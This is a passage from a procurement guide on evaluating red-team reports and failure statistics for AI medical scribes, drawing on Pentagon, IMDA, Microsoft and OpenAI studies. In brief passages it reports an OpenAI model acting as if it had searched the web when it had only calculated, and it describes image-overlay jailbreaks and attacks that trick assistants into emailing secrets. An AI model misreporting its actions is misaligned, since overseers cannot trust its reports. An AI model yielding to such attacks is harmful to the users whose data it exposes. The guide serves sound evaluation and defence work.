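IMDA gave its annotators a written guide to what counted as harmful, including how to treat borderline cases, and trained them to use it. It recommends drawing up such a guide in consultation, so that the threshold reflects local expectations. For clinical findings, two clinicians could grade independently without knowing which product they are assessing, and a third could settle any disagreements. They should grade severity separately from correctness. The workshop's categories included vague answers, bad prioritisation and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), any of which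 can be trivial or fatal depending on the case. If the graders use the purchasing rules' definitions of critical, major and minor nonconformance, the contracting officer won't have to convert their grades later.

**Removing duplicates.** Suppose a dozen nurses each catch the scribe dropping the word "no", one from "no chest pain", another from "no fever" and so on. The twelve findings probably reflect one kind of failure, which the supplier may be able to fix all at once, so counting them separately exaggerates the number of problems. But deleting eleven loses information, because twelve people finding a fault independently suggests that ordinary users will find it too, whereas twelve variations from one determined bounty hunter would not.

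The best solution is to group related findings under a single failure and keep the individual reports, with an anonymous code for each tester. IMDA used software to cluster its English-language results by topic and had people look for themes across all the languages. Organisers can also reduce duplication during the exercise. Securingdev suggested that they announce when they have seen enough of one type of finding, which would have spared the graders many of those 150 submissions. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether it counted its 800 findings before or after any such grouping, or how many a second person confirmed.

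### Reporting the results

Balazadeh and colleagues published each of their 32 prompts with the model's answer, the type of fault and the result of the repeat test, so a reader can check the case about the knee and dispute the doctor's judgement. IMDA named the four models it tested and broke down the successful attempts by category of bias and by language, but warned that the figures were only indicative.

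The Pentagon released much less. When DefenseScoop asked which LLMs it had used, a spokesperson replied that the organisers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from testers, but a weaker one for withholding them from the public after testing ends. The spokesperson said that the findings included demographic bias that could affect military healthcare. The CDAO has not published the findings, their severity, or how they were distributed across the three models.

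The Pentagon promised two products that would have been useful to other buyers. Its announcement, which OrangeSlices AI reprinted as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, said the exercise would lead to benchmark datasets, fixed sets of test cases built from the crowd's work, for evaluating future vendors and tools. Matthew Johnson, who led the pilot for the CDAO, spoke of "generating a mass of testing data", as Nextgov reported in *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities*. A spokesperson also told DefenseScoop that the CDAO was producing a playbook to help other parts of the department run crowdsourced exercises.

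Neither the playbook nor the datasets from the medicine pilot appear to have been made public. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), a set of slides from September 2025, still listed crowdsourcing as one of the Pentagon's three approaches to assuring AI, alongside automation and drawing on several disciplines. The slides cover a responsible-AI toolkit and a portal for sharing tools, but not the pilot's playbook or datasets. In May 2026 the page for CDAO's *AI Assurance* initiative had only the words "Coming Soon" under its title. Two older documents are easy to mistake for the playbook. One is a generative AI toolkit, which the office launched in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (CDAO, 2024), weeks before it announced the pilot. The other is the CDAO's playbook for ordinary software bug bounties, which allows four weeks each for preparation, the live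 bounty and the review. That timetable is a reasonable first guess for a clinical exercise, but the document does not cover grading medical answers. The pilot's playbook and datasets may exist inside the department, where a military hospital could ask for them.

Something similar happened with the CAMLIS exercise, whose report the government never released, reportedly for political reasons. Kennedy and colleagues describe an exercise with two teams, products from four model owners, and six categories of risk from a NIST framework, which the participants had to evaluate as well as apply. They call the results scientifically significant but give hardly any, and they refer to the government partner as undisclosed. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identified the partner as NIST and reported that about 40 researchers had found 139 new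 ways to make the systems fail in two days.

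## Checking who ran the test and what was tested

An official buying an AI scribe may receive a red-team report that somebody else commissioned. A supplier might attach it to a bid, or another hospital might pass it on. Even serious, well-documented findings may have little to do with the product on offer, so the official should first find out who did the testing, what they tested and how.

People use the term "red teaming" for very different activities, so readers can't tell from the term alone what a test involved. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six publicly described exercises and 104 research papers. The six exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a mixed group of models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Some organisers ran one round of tests, while others used each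 round to plan the next. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, and others for anything "harmful". Crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, whereas two companies described testing that continued for six or seven months before release.

The research papers varied just as much. In 20 of them, people wrote the attacks by hand, in 42 they also used AI, and the rest relied on automated searches or attacks on a particular component. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that the reviewers thought nobody would accept, such as leaks of private information.

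Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. All six exercises they surveyed found problems, yet none led the developer to withhold the model, and the companies published so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't judge whether they were adequate. Feffer and colleagues were criticising how companies and regulators talk about red teaming more than the practice itself, which in every case exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The survey relied on what companies chose to disclose about models that are now several generations old.

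The survey ends with a bank of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise. They cover which version the testers will examine, what level of risk is acceptable, what might bias the team, and who is responsible for fixing the problems the team finds. Feffer and colleagues wrote the questions as a starting point for people planning an exercise, but a buyer can ask many of the same questions about a completed report.

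### Who commissioned and paid for it

Whoever commissions an exercise usually decides its scope, its length and whether anyone else sees the results. A scribe company could pay for three exercises and attach only the most favorable report to its bid. That report could be entirely accurate and still give the buyer a false picture of the product.

Feffer and colleagues also warn that conflicting interests may keep in-house teams from ever recommending a drastic step such as blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it. Hiring an outside firm helps less if the supplier pays and the firm hopes for more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. It also points to AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence.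 These proposals concern audits of the largest AI developers, but a hospital can ask a scribe company's testers for the same disclosure.

Agencies have conflicts of interest too. A programme office that has promised its doctors an AI scribe by spring has reason to prefer a short exercise with a reassuring result.

Independent testers may also lack skill. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many buyers struggle to tell whether a firm can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The difference matters because an AI medical scribe that resists every packaged jailbreak may still leave out a patient's penicillin allergy. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide from a software security group, lists warning signs that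 can help buyers tell the difference.

### Whether they tested the model or the product

An ambient scribe combines an LLM with a microphone, speech recognition, standing instructions to the model, a note template and a connection to the patient record. If testers type transcripts straight into the LLM, they won't find speech recognition errors, such as "fifteen milligrams" transcribed as "fifty milligrams". They may also report failures that the finished product's filters would have caught. A report on the LLM alone can therefore make a scribe look better or worse than it is.

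By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, some of them models and others complete applications. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks that work on a model alone may not work on the product built on it, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around the model will probably miss important weaknesses.

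One of their examples is an AI application that processed video using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program that involves no AI. Because of a weakness in that version, an attacker could upload a specially made file and trick the server into contacting internal systems that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. Microsoft's developers updated the program and isolated it from the network. Even thorough testing of the language model would not have revealed this fault.

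Bullwinkel and colleagues work for Microsoft and describe only five cases in detail. They don't say how often a result from a bare model failed to carry over to a product, so a buyer can't use their account to decide how much less weight to give a model-only report. The account is still a good reason to ask for a list of the components that the testers covered.

The same LLM also carries different risks in different products. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast a creative-writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records. A hospital may learn little about the records tool from even an excellent report on the writing assistant.

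### Which version and settings

The report should give the exact version of the model tested and the dates of testing. Suppliers sell several models under one name, replace them without changing the name, and sometimes offer government customers a different edition from the public one.

Settings can matter as much as the version. They include the standing instructions, the content filters, the note template, the language and whether the product can search other records. Suppose the supplier tested its scribe with a filter that blocks any drug name missing from the transcript, but the hospital's edition has that filter switched off. The report would then describe a safer product than the hospital is buying.

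The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to match real use as closely as practical in the form of the prompts, the style of interaction and the difficulty of the tasks. It also advises those who adjust a test between runs to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. The guide expressly excludes red teaming, but its advice suits a red-team report equally well. Without a record of adjustments, a reader can't tell whether a low failure rate reflects the product or a test that was adjusted until the results were favourable.

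### What the testers could access

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that developers usually decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. It adds that many rigorous audits require more than sending prompts and reading the answers. A hospital may not need to see inside the model to learn whether an AI scribe omits allergies, but it would need more access to learn why.

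Testers should at least be able to use every kind of input that users will have. Microsoft's red team once tested a model that accepted both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers overlaid the same kind of instruction on an image. Testers with only a text box would have called the model safe. A test of a scribe would have the same flaw if testers had only clean transcripts, or only audio from one speaker in a quiet room.

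Giving testers too much access can make a product look less safe than it is. Feffer and colleagues found that companies sometimes gave experts models without the usual safeguards. Such tests show what the safeguards have to stop, but their failure counts don't measure how often the product fails as sold.

Limited time, like limited access, restricts what testers can find. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with little time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce and could leave harder ones untested. If each clinician had half an hour and was paid a bonus for every finding, it is not reassuring that they found no complex medication errors.

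### What is missing from the report

If a report lists forty biased answers and no dosing errors, the absence of dosing errors is reassuring only if the testers looked for them. Feffer and colleagues ask evaluators to name any significant risks they knowingly left out. Organisers had published specific examples of harmful output in only three of their six cases. The fullest disclosure was a dataset of 38,961 attacks.

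CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 red-teaming resources and related evaluation tools and warned that a tool designed for one threat can mislead a team concerned with another. For example, a program that tries to trick an AI office assistant into emailing secrets doesn't fully measure the risk that the assistant will damage computer systems by itself while helping an honest user. Similarly, a report about hackers stealing a clinic's notes wouldn't show whether the notes are accurate.

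Buyers should also look for the number of attempts, the findings that graders rejected, and evidence for any claim that the supplier has fixed a fault. "Mitigated" may mean that someone repeated the test and the failure did not recur, or only that someone gave the model a new instruction.

Some omissions are legitimate. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but may withhold details that would help people build weapons or attack systems. Few clinical findings are that dangerous, but if one is, such as a reliable way to extract patient records, the supplier can give the agency a confidential version.

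### Whether an outsider could repeat it

To repeat a finding, an outsider needs the prompt or recording, the system's version and settings, and the rule graders used to call the answer a failure. The report should also include the number of times the testers ran each prompt. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, because one picture of a male boss and a female secretary would have shown very little.

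If nobody can reproduce a report's findings, some may still be real failures, but the buyer cannot tell them from a grader's mistakes or faults the supplier has since corrected. Claims of good performance are just as hard to check. The easiest remedy is for agency staff to rerun ten findings on the product in the bid. If most of them reappear, the report probably applies to that product. If none do, the version, settings or components may differ, and the supplier should explain which.

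### When the supplier is the source

Much of the information a buyer receives comes from the supplier. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how well such self-reports serve public agencies. They used the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. Two researchers independently scored 39 completed forms for how much they disclosed, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

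Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score on that topic. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Another claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Some suppliers answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as cutting the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. A hospital buying a scribe should expect the same kind of answer, but minutes saved per note don't measure whether the note is correct.

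The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so suppliers treated them partly as advertising. They also feared that public-records laws would reveal their methods to competitors. Some couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what was in its training data. Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to use the forms to start a conversation and to rely on audits, trials or tests for the technical assessment.

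The study covers general disclosures, not red-team reports, and suppliers may write more freely in a confidential bid than on a public form. It also measured how much suppliers disclosed, not whether their disclosures were true. Still, the pressures the interviewees described would apply at least as strongly to a document about a product's failures.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found a similar weakness among the developers of the underlying models. They scored 186 developer reports and 248 later sources, mostly independent, from 0 to 3 for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers selected sources. They found independent studies by searching for the topics, so these studies had already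 evaluated something relevant, but they included developers' reports because a model had been released.

M-26-04 allows agencies to request suppliers' own bias evaluations and benchmark scores. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) argues that this lets suppliers evaluate themselves. Hickok, whose advocacy group has long pressed for independent evaluation, objects that companies can tune a model to popular benchmarks, that the memo sets no minimum level of detail for their documents, and that government "cannot outsource its testing and evaluation to the very parties who benefit". According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury made much the same complaint about companies that write and grade their own tests. Chowdhury then headed Humane Intelligence, which organises crowdsourced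 red-teaming.

The criticism is accurate for M-26-04, but that memo supplements M-25-22, which still directs agencies to test bids where practicable. Departments can also add their own requirements. The Department of Energy (2026) based mandatory documentation standards and contractual safeguards on M-26-04. But a hurried agency may collect the supplier's documents and treat the testing as done.

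The federal government is building some capacity to test AI itself. NIST has announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation will help GSA develop ways to evaluate AI on USAi, a shared platform for federal agencies. FedScoop reported that the center and GSA also plan "guidelines and checklists" for other agencies. USAi is a general platform, so a hospital would still have to arrange its own test of an AI scribe.

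Supplier evidence costs the agency almost nothing and exists before the agency has chosen a product or arranged its own test. In-house teams can also examine a system before release and see parts of it that outsiders can't, as Microsoft's did. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which developers' internal teams assess a model and third parties, where appropriate, confirm the results or add expertise. Reuel and colleagues criticize developers' reports but accept that only developers can authoritatively report some facts, including where training data came from.

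The argument from access is strongest when the seller made the model, but many scribe companies rent theirs, and a reseller may know even less about it. Vought acknowledged in M-26-04 that vendors further removed from the original developer generally have less information, and told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. A small scribe company may therefore have little more access to its LLM than the hospital does, although it should know its own instructions, filters and speech recognition well.

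A supplier has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so a buyer should believe an admitted failure and ask a follow-up question about it. A claim that testers found nothing serious needs support from someone who doesn't profit from the sale.

### Checklist for a red-team report

An official can fill in most of this list from the report and ask the supplier for the rest. During a competition, these questions should go through the contracting officer so that the agency treats bidders alike.

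| Check | Ask for | Be cautious if |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned and paid for it | The client, the payer and the testers; their financial ties; any other exercises on the same product | The supplier picked this report from several, or could veto what the testers wrote |
| Model or product | A list of the components tested | Testers used only the underlying LLM, or skipped the speech recognition or the link to patient records |
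| Version and settings | Exact version, test dates, standing instructions, filters, templates and languages | The report gives only a brand name, or the settings differ from those in the bid |
| Access | Types of input, hours per tester, safeguards on or off, legal or technical restrictions | Testers lacked something that real users will have, or worked without safeguards that the product includes |
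| Omissions | Harms that nobody tested, number of attempts, rejected findings, proof of fixes | A serious clinical harm is absent and the supplier can't say whether anyone looked for it |
| Repeatability | Prompts or recordings, grading rules, number of runs | Agency staff can't reproduce a sample of findings on the product in the bid, and the supplier can't explain why |

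## What the number of findings says about the product

The Pentagon summed up its medicine pilot in one number, over 800 findings. A buyer with a similar report on the product and version it is considering can treat each confirmed finding as evidence that the product can fail in that way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as an "existence proof", and it requires no statistics. But most buyers also want to know how often the product fails and whether a competitor's fails less, and they can't learn either from a total.

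### Failures out of how many attempts

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of attempts, so the two totals used here are invented, though either is plausible for 200 people testing a chatbot. If the testers made 2,000 attempts, or about ten each, 800 failures would be a rate of 40%, which would rule out almost any clinical use. If they made 20,000, the rate would be 4%, which might be tolerable in a tool whose drafts a doctor checks, depending on what the failures are.

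Drug regulators face the same difficulty. Doctors report suspected side effects voluntarily, so the number of reports depends on both how often the drug does harm and how willing doctors are to report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to work out how common a side effect is.

The agency also has to know what the organisers counted as one attempt. Suppose an AI scribe omits a drug from 5% of its notes. If testers play each recorded visit to it ten times, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten notes will lack the drug (1 − 0.95^10). An organiser who counts notes will report a failure rate of 5%, while one who counts visits with at least one failed note will report 40%.

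Even developers' own reports can leave the rate of harmful answers unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which recorded harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't publish how many were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced harmful answers but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

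### Comparing two products

Suppose a crowd reports 300 findings against one chatbot and 200 against another. If testers made 5,000 attempts on the first and 2,000 on the second, the failure rates are 6% and 10%, so the chatbot with more findings did better. If the attempts were independent, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

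Detecting smaller gaps requires much larger exercises. By Kaur's calculation, testers would need about 3,700 attempts on each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

These calculations account only for chance. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates can be compared only if they also measure the same thing and the measurements are valid for both systems. They criticise a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The researchers had given the new method 392 tries at each harmful request and picked the most promising answer, but had judged the old method on a single answer. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a small Llama 2 model 160 plain requests with no attack method and sampled 50 answers to each at a highly random setting. For 83% of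 the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study using a similar grader had reported 31% for a single answer. So if one bidder's testers could retry as often as they liked and another's could not, the two failure rates aren't comparable.

Grading errors alone can also create a gap between two products' reported rates. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer in 5% of attempts, and graders catch 90% of the harmful answers from both. The graders also wrongly mark as harmful 1% of the first chatbot's good answers and 6% of the second's, perhaps because the second words its warnings oddly. The reported rates would be about 5.5% and 10.2%, nearly the same gap as in the first example, although the chatbots are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which automated graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful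 one but rarely did so with other models. An agency can check for this by having clinicians regrade a random sample of answers from each product, including answers that the first graders passed.

The wording of the instructions can also change the rate, as Feffer and colleagues found in their simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds the make-up of the team and the number of rounds of attack as factors. To compare suppliers, a buyer therefore needs one exercise in which the same people test both products under the same instructions, preferably on the same cases. Using the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because differences in their difficulty affect both products alike. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, makes this point about giving every model the same prompts.

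### When testers find nothing

If a product's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. A product with a 1% failure rate therefore has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. If 300 attempts produce no failures, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The "rule of three" approximates the upper 95% limit on the failure rate as 3/n after n attempts with no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI red teaming and calculates that a bound of 1% requires exactly 299 trials without a failure, and a bound of 1 in 1,000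 requires 2,995. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires almost 30,000. If each attempt took a clinician ten minutes, 3,000 attempts would take 500 hours and 30,000 would take 5,000.

The bound is still useful. Kaur argues against dismissing clean results altogether, and the arithmetic supports that argument for common failures. If a hospital would reject an AI scribe that left out an allergy in one note out of fifty, a few hundred clean attempts are good evidence that the scribe being tested does better. They provide almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000 visits, which a large network could still see every week.

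The rule is easy to apply to the wrong n. If only 60 of the 300 attempts involved a patient with an allergy, the upper limit for allergy errors is about 5%, because the scribe could not have made one in the other 240. One failure in 300 attempts raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, which is a larger change than people expect.

Missed failures are a more serious problem, because a clean result may mean only that nobody noticed them. If testers and graders together catch four failures in five, the upper bound on the failure rate from 300 clean attempts rises to about 1.25%. Kaur recommends measuring the detection rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault. A hospital could include a version of the scribe with a planted fault among the masked products and see what share of testers report it. Kaur would also ask how often the procedure flags an acceptable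 product, since a crowd that finds serious bias in every chatbot doesn't help the buyer judge the one under review.

The probability that the rate is under the limit depends on both the test result and what the agency had reason to believe before the test, so a 95% confidence level doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. The agency can combine its prior belief with the result using Bayes' rule.

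### Many attempts by the same person

The rule of three requires independent attempts, and the attempts in a crowdsourced exercise aren't independent. A pharmacist will keep asking about drug doses, and someone who has found a weakness will usually try it again. Fifteen attempts by one person therefore provide less information than one attempt each by fifteen people.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965:

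design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts by the same person, or the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number of independent attempts. Suppose 200 people make 15 attempts each, and ρ is 0.1, an invented but modest value. The design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, so the 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 1,250 independent ones. If none of them produced a failure, the upper limit is about 0.24%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent attempts. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial.

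Asking each person for more attempts helps surprisingly little, because the effective number of attempts can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ. For these 200 people that limit is 2,000, below the 3,000 needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000. Five hundred people making 14 attempts each would just reach 3,000. When money is limited, an agency should usually recruit more clinicians for shorter sessions.

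There seems to be no published value of ρ for clinicians testing a medical AI, so 0.1 may be too low. In *Who Gets Named*, the correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258, and 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones. With that correlation, the 3,000 attempts in the example would be worth about 650. Those answers were clustered by prompt rather than by person, and a crowd's attempts can be related in other ways too. Twenty people who all test the same fictional patient may fail or succeed together because of something in the patient's record, and members of a team share ideas. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the correction from the scores themselves, provided the organiser has recorded which attempts belong together.

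The formula treats a person's attempts as similar, so it doesn't allow for a tester who learns from each answer and uses it to design the next prompt. In Kaur's view, an expert who makes a hundred attempts this way has run a single trial, or campaign, and a second should start again with a different operator. On that strict view, 200 people who each spent an afternoon adapting their attacks ran 200 trials. If all of them failed to break the product, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of such afternoons in which a tester breaks it. That limit is useful evidence of the product's resistance to attack, but it is not a failure rate per note or per answer.

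### Failures that nobody has found yet

Suppose graders sort 800 findings into 120 types, such as "drops a negation" or "invents an allergy". Forty types appear only once and 20 appear twice. The types that appear only once are the best clue to how many types the crowd has missed. A large number of them suggests that there are more to find, but if nearly every type recurs, the testers have probably found most of what they are going to find.

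The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next finding will be of a new type at roughly the number of types seen once, divided by the number of findings. Here that is 40/800, or 5%. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, but the idea was largely Alan Turing's, from the wartime work on the Enigma code.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species remain unseen. Their Chao1 estimate of the total takes the number of types already seen and adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. In the example, this gives 120 + 40²/(2 × 20) = 160. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing estimation to the deployment of machine-learning systems, describes Chao's method as a lower bound. The agency should therefore read the result as at least 160 types, including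 at least 40 that testers have not yet found.

Together, the two estimates imply that 40 or more undiscovered types share about 5% of future findings, so on average each would account for at most about one finding in 800. Even a type that rare matters if it is a tenfold overdose. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their method ignores how severe a failure is. They argue that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if a vanishingly rare one can do unlimited damage.

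The 5% is a chance per finding. To get the chance per attempt, the agency again needs the missing number of attempts. If the 800 findings came from 20,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type of failure is about 40/20,000, or 0.2%. If they came from 2,000 attempts, it is 2%.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee for the Good-Turing method. With 800 independent findings, the guarantee puts the estimate within about 18 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst case, but an agency that needs a firm upper limit can't get a useful one from 800 findings this way.

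Organisers are also tempted to check the estimate after every batch and stop when it looks low, which invalidates a guarantee designed for a fixed number of tests. Li and colleagues offer an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it. On records of AI coding sessions, this limit was tighter than a standard Good-Turing limit, but it still took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. The coding failures fell into 538 categories. A medical scribe with fewer kinds of failure might need fewer sessions, but a hospital doesn't know in advance how many kinds its scribe has.

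**How crowds bias these estimates.** Both methods treat the findings as independent draws from one unchanging source, but red-team crowds break this assumption in several ways. A bounty hunter who submits thirty versions of one weakness makes a type that would have been reported once look common, so the estimate comes out too low. Counting each type only once per tester removes most of that problem. Prizes for originality make the estimate too high, because testers stop reporting what others have already found and more types end up with a single report. Announcing that the organisers have seen enough of one type, as securingdev suggested, has the same effect.

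Removing duplicates before counting distorts the estimate most. If the organisers keep one report for each of the 120 types, every type appears exactly once and the estimated chance of a new one is 100%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the Good-Turing figure as a guide to when software is ready for release. It excludes public bug archives because people file most defects once, however many users meet them, and it calls for automatic records of how many users each defect affects. The estimate is conservative only on average, although the paper describes it as a conservative upper bound. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate was at or above the true figure in just 53% of samples.

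The number of types also depends on the graders, because a grader who splits negation errors into several types will count more one-offs than one who groups them. The agency should set the sorting rule before the exercise and apply it to every product.

Neither estimate includes failures that only specialists missing from the crowd would have recognised. The 5% applies to the next finding by a similar crowd with similar instructions, not to the next failure in a clinic.

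### From the exercise to the clinic

Red-teamers look for trouble, so the failure rate they find is usually higher than the rate in ordinary use, but it isn't a reliable upper limit on that rate. Clever testers may skip dull conditions that cause many real failures, such as a long visit with a fan running and two people talking at once. Kaur argues mathematically that without some assumption connecting the test inputs to real ones, even a perfect test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures may be concentrated in inputs that testers almost never tried and users send often.

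There is now good evidence that hard prompts can be poor predictors of real behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared two ways of forecasting how OpenAI's new models would misbehave after release. One method used hard prompts, chosen because they had previously caused misbehaviour. The other took an ordinary sample of past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the ordinary sample.

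The ordinary sample also gave usable estimates of the rates, generally within a factor of two to five. But it badly underestimated the rate of one fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues work at OpenAI and studied the company's own chat traffic, without file attachments or business accounts, so their error margins may not hold for a hospital, though the method should transfer better. With patients' consent, a hospital could play the scribe a random sample of recorded visits instead of asking people to invent difficult ones.

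When an agency has only the red-team results, it can partly correct them with an operational profile, which describes the inputs and conditions expected in real use and how often each occurs. The agency calculates a failure rate for each kind of input, then averages the rates, weighted by how common each kind is in its clinics. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Kind of visit | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real visits |
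|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, one patient | 200 | 2 | 1% | 80% |
| With an interpreter | 800 | 48 | 6% | 15% |
| Contradictory history or medication list | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 5% |
| All | 2,000 | 250 | 12.5% | 100% |

The crowd's overall rate is 12.5%, but the reweighted rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.7%, a difference large enough to change a decision. The reweighted rate is also less certain than it looks, because 80% of its weight comes from the 200 routine attempts, in which testers found two failures. Those data are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.1% to 3.6% for routine visits, which by itself would put the overall rate between about 2% and 4.8%.

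Reweighting corrects the mix of visits but not what testers did within each kind. If they treated every interpreter visit as an attack, switching languages mid-sentence to confuse the scribe, then 6% is the rate under attack, and reweighting can't convert it to a rate for ordinary use. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of visit that nobody tested.

Li and colleagues' method can handle test cases whose mix differs from real use. It requires knowing how much more or less likely each case was in the test than in use, and no real case can be too rare in the test. Free exploration doesn't meet the first requirement, because nobody knows how likely a nurse was to think of a particular prompt. Assigned cases can meet both. If an organiser draws a quarter of the cases at random from the clinic's ordinary mix and draws the rest with any odds it likes, provided it knows them, no case needs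 a weight above four. Testers can then use three-quarters of the cases for difficult patients, and the agency can still estimate what would happen with ordinary ones, provided that the testers behave like ordinary users.

Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. For failures this rare, a targeted attack by experts is a better use of time than a larger random sample, even though it doesn't show how often the failures occur. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose a similar and sensible division of labour, with red teaming to identify failures and field testing to determine how extensive they are in regular use.

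### Data the agency must require

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about advanced AI models and found only one measure for which the developer gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information needed to correct for related attempts. An agency should write its data requirements into the solicitation or the testing contract, because it can rarely reconstruct the data later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier ones weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

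| Data to require | Use |
|---|---|
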